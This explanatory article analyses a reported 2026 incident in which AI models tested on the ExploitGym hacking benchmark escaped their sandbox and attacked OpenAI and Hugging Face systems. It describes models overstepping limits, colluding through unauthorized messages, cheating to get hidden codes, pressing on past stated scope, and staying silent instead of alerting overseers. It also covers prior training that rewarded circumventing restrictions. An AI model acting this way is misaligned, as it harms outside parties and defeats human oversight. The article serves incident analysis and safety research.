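In July 2026, a set of very difficult tasks with no good way to stop contributed to a serious security breach, although nobody had designed them to test conduct. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software inside an isolated test environment. The models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company had not intended to release.

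The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must use a software weakness to obtain a hidden code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the test's builders had suspected some tasks might be impossible. According to OpenAI, there were 198 tasks that none of its models had answered correctly before the incident.

Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved before, which make up 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Part of this difference is expected, because a model that quickly finishes its task has no reason to ask for help. Still, the unauthorized cooperation was concentrated on tasks where the models were stuck.

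OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that models rarely gave up on a task. They could become more likely to take part in the messaging and the attacks as tasks got harder and as they reasoned more. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow, to find the limits of their abilities.

The report describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that drew other models away from their assigned goals. OpenAI says that attempts to look up the answers online were a primary driver of the incident. The test also lacked safeguards that the company uses in its products.

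The word "impossible" is stronger than the evidence, because a record of failures can't prove that no solution exists. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says the models were trying to solve "hard tasks". Whether the models believed a task was impossible may have affected their behavior more than whether it was. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one model recorded that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons to continue.

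Impossibility does not explain all of the persistence either. Most of the models had already obtained the hidden code by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the code, so many continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not have raised their scores.

Earlier training had probably encouraged this behavior. In one training task, a model had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the program it was using had no way to set the time. The model got around its restrictions to make the change and received a reward. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. It says faults in its systems and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. Attempts to get around restrictions became more common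 during one training run that contributed to the model.

Some of the models read the messages, judged the activity to be wrong and declined to join in. Their refusal shows that a pass was possible, just as a reference policy's success shows that a maze can be solved. According to Axios, though, only a handful of the roughly 1,200 models involved considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI did not publish a rerun of the test with an exit like the one in ImpossibleBench, so nobody knows how much of the activity an exit would have prevented. The company built a new test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks outside systems. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. GPT-5's cheating also varied greatly with the setting. OpenAI's experiments changed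 several things at once, so they don't show which of them mattered.

OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Chen and colleagues' retail results suggest that this training also needs feasible tasks, because a model could otherwise earn the reward by calling every hard task broken. For the 198 unsolved tasks, a grader cannot mark "this is impossible" as right or wrong, because nobody knows whether they can be solved, but it can reward a model for accurately reporting what it tried and then stopping.
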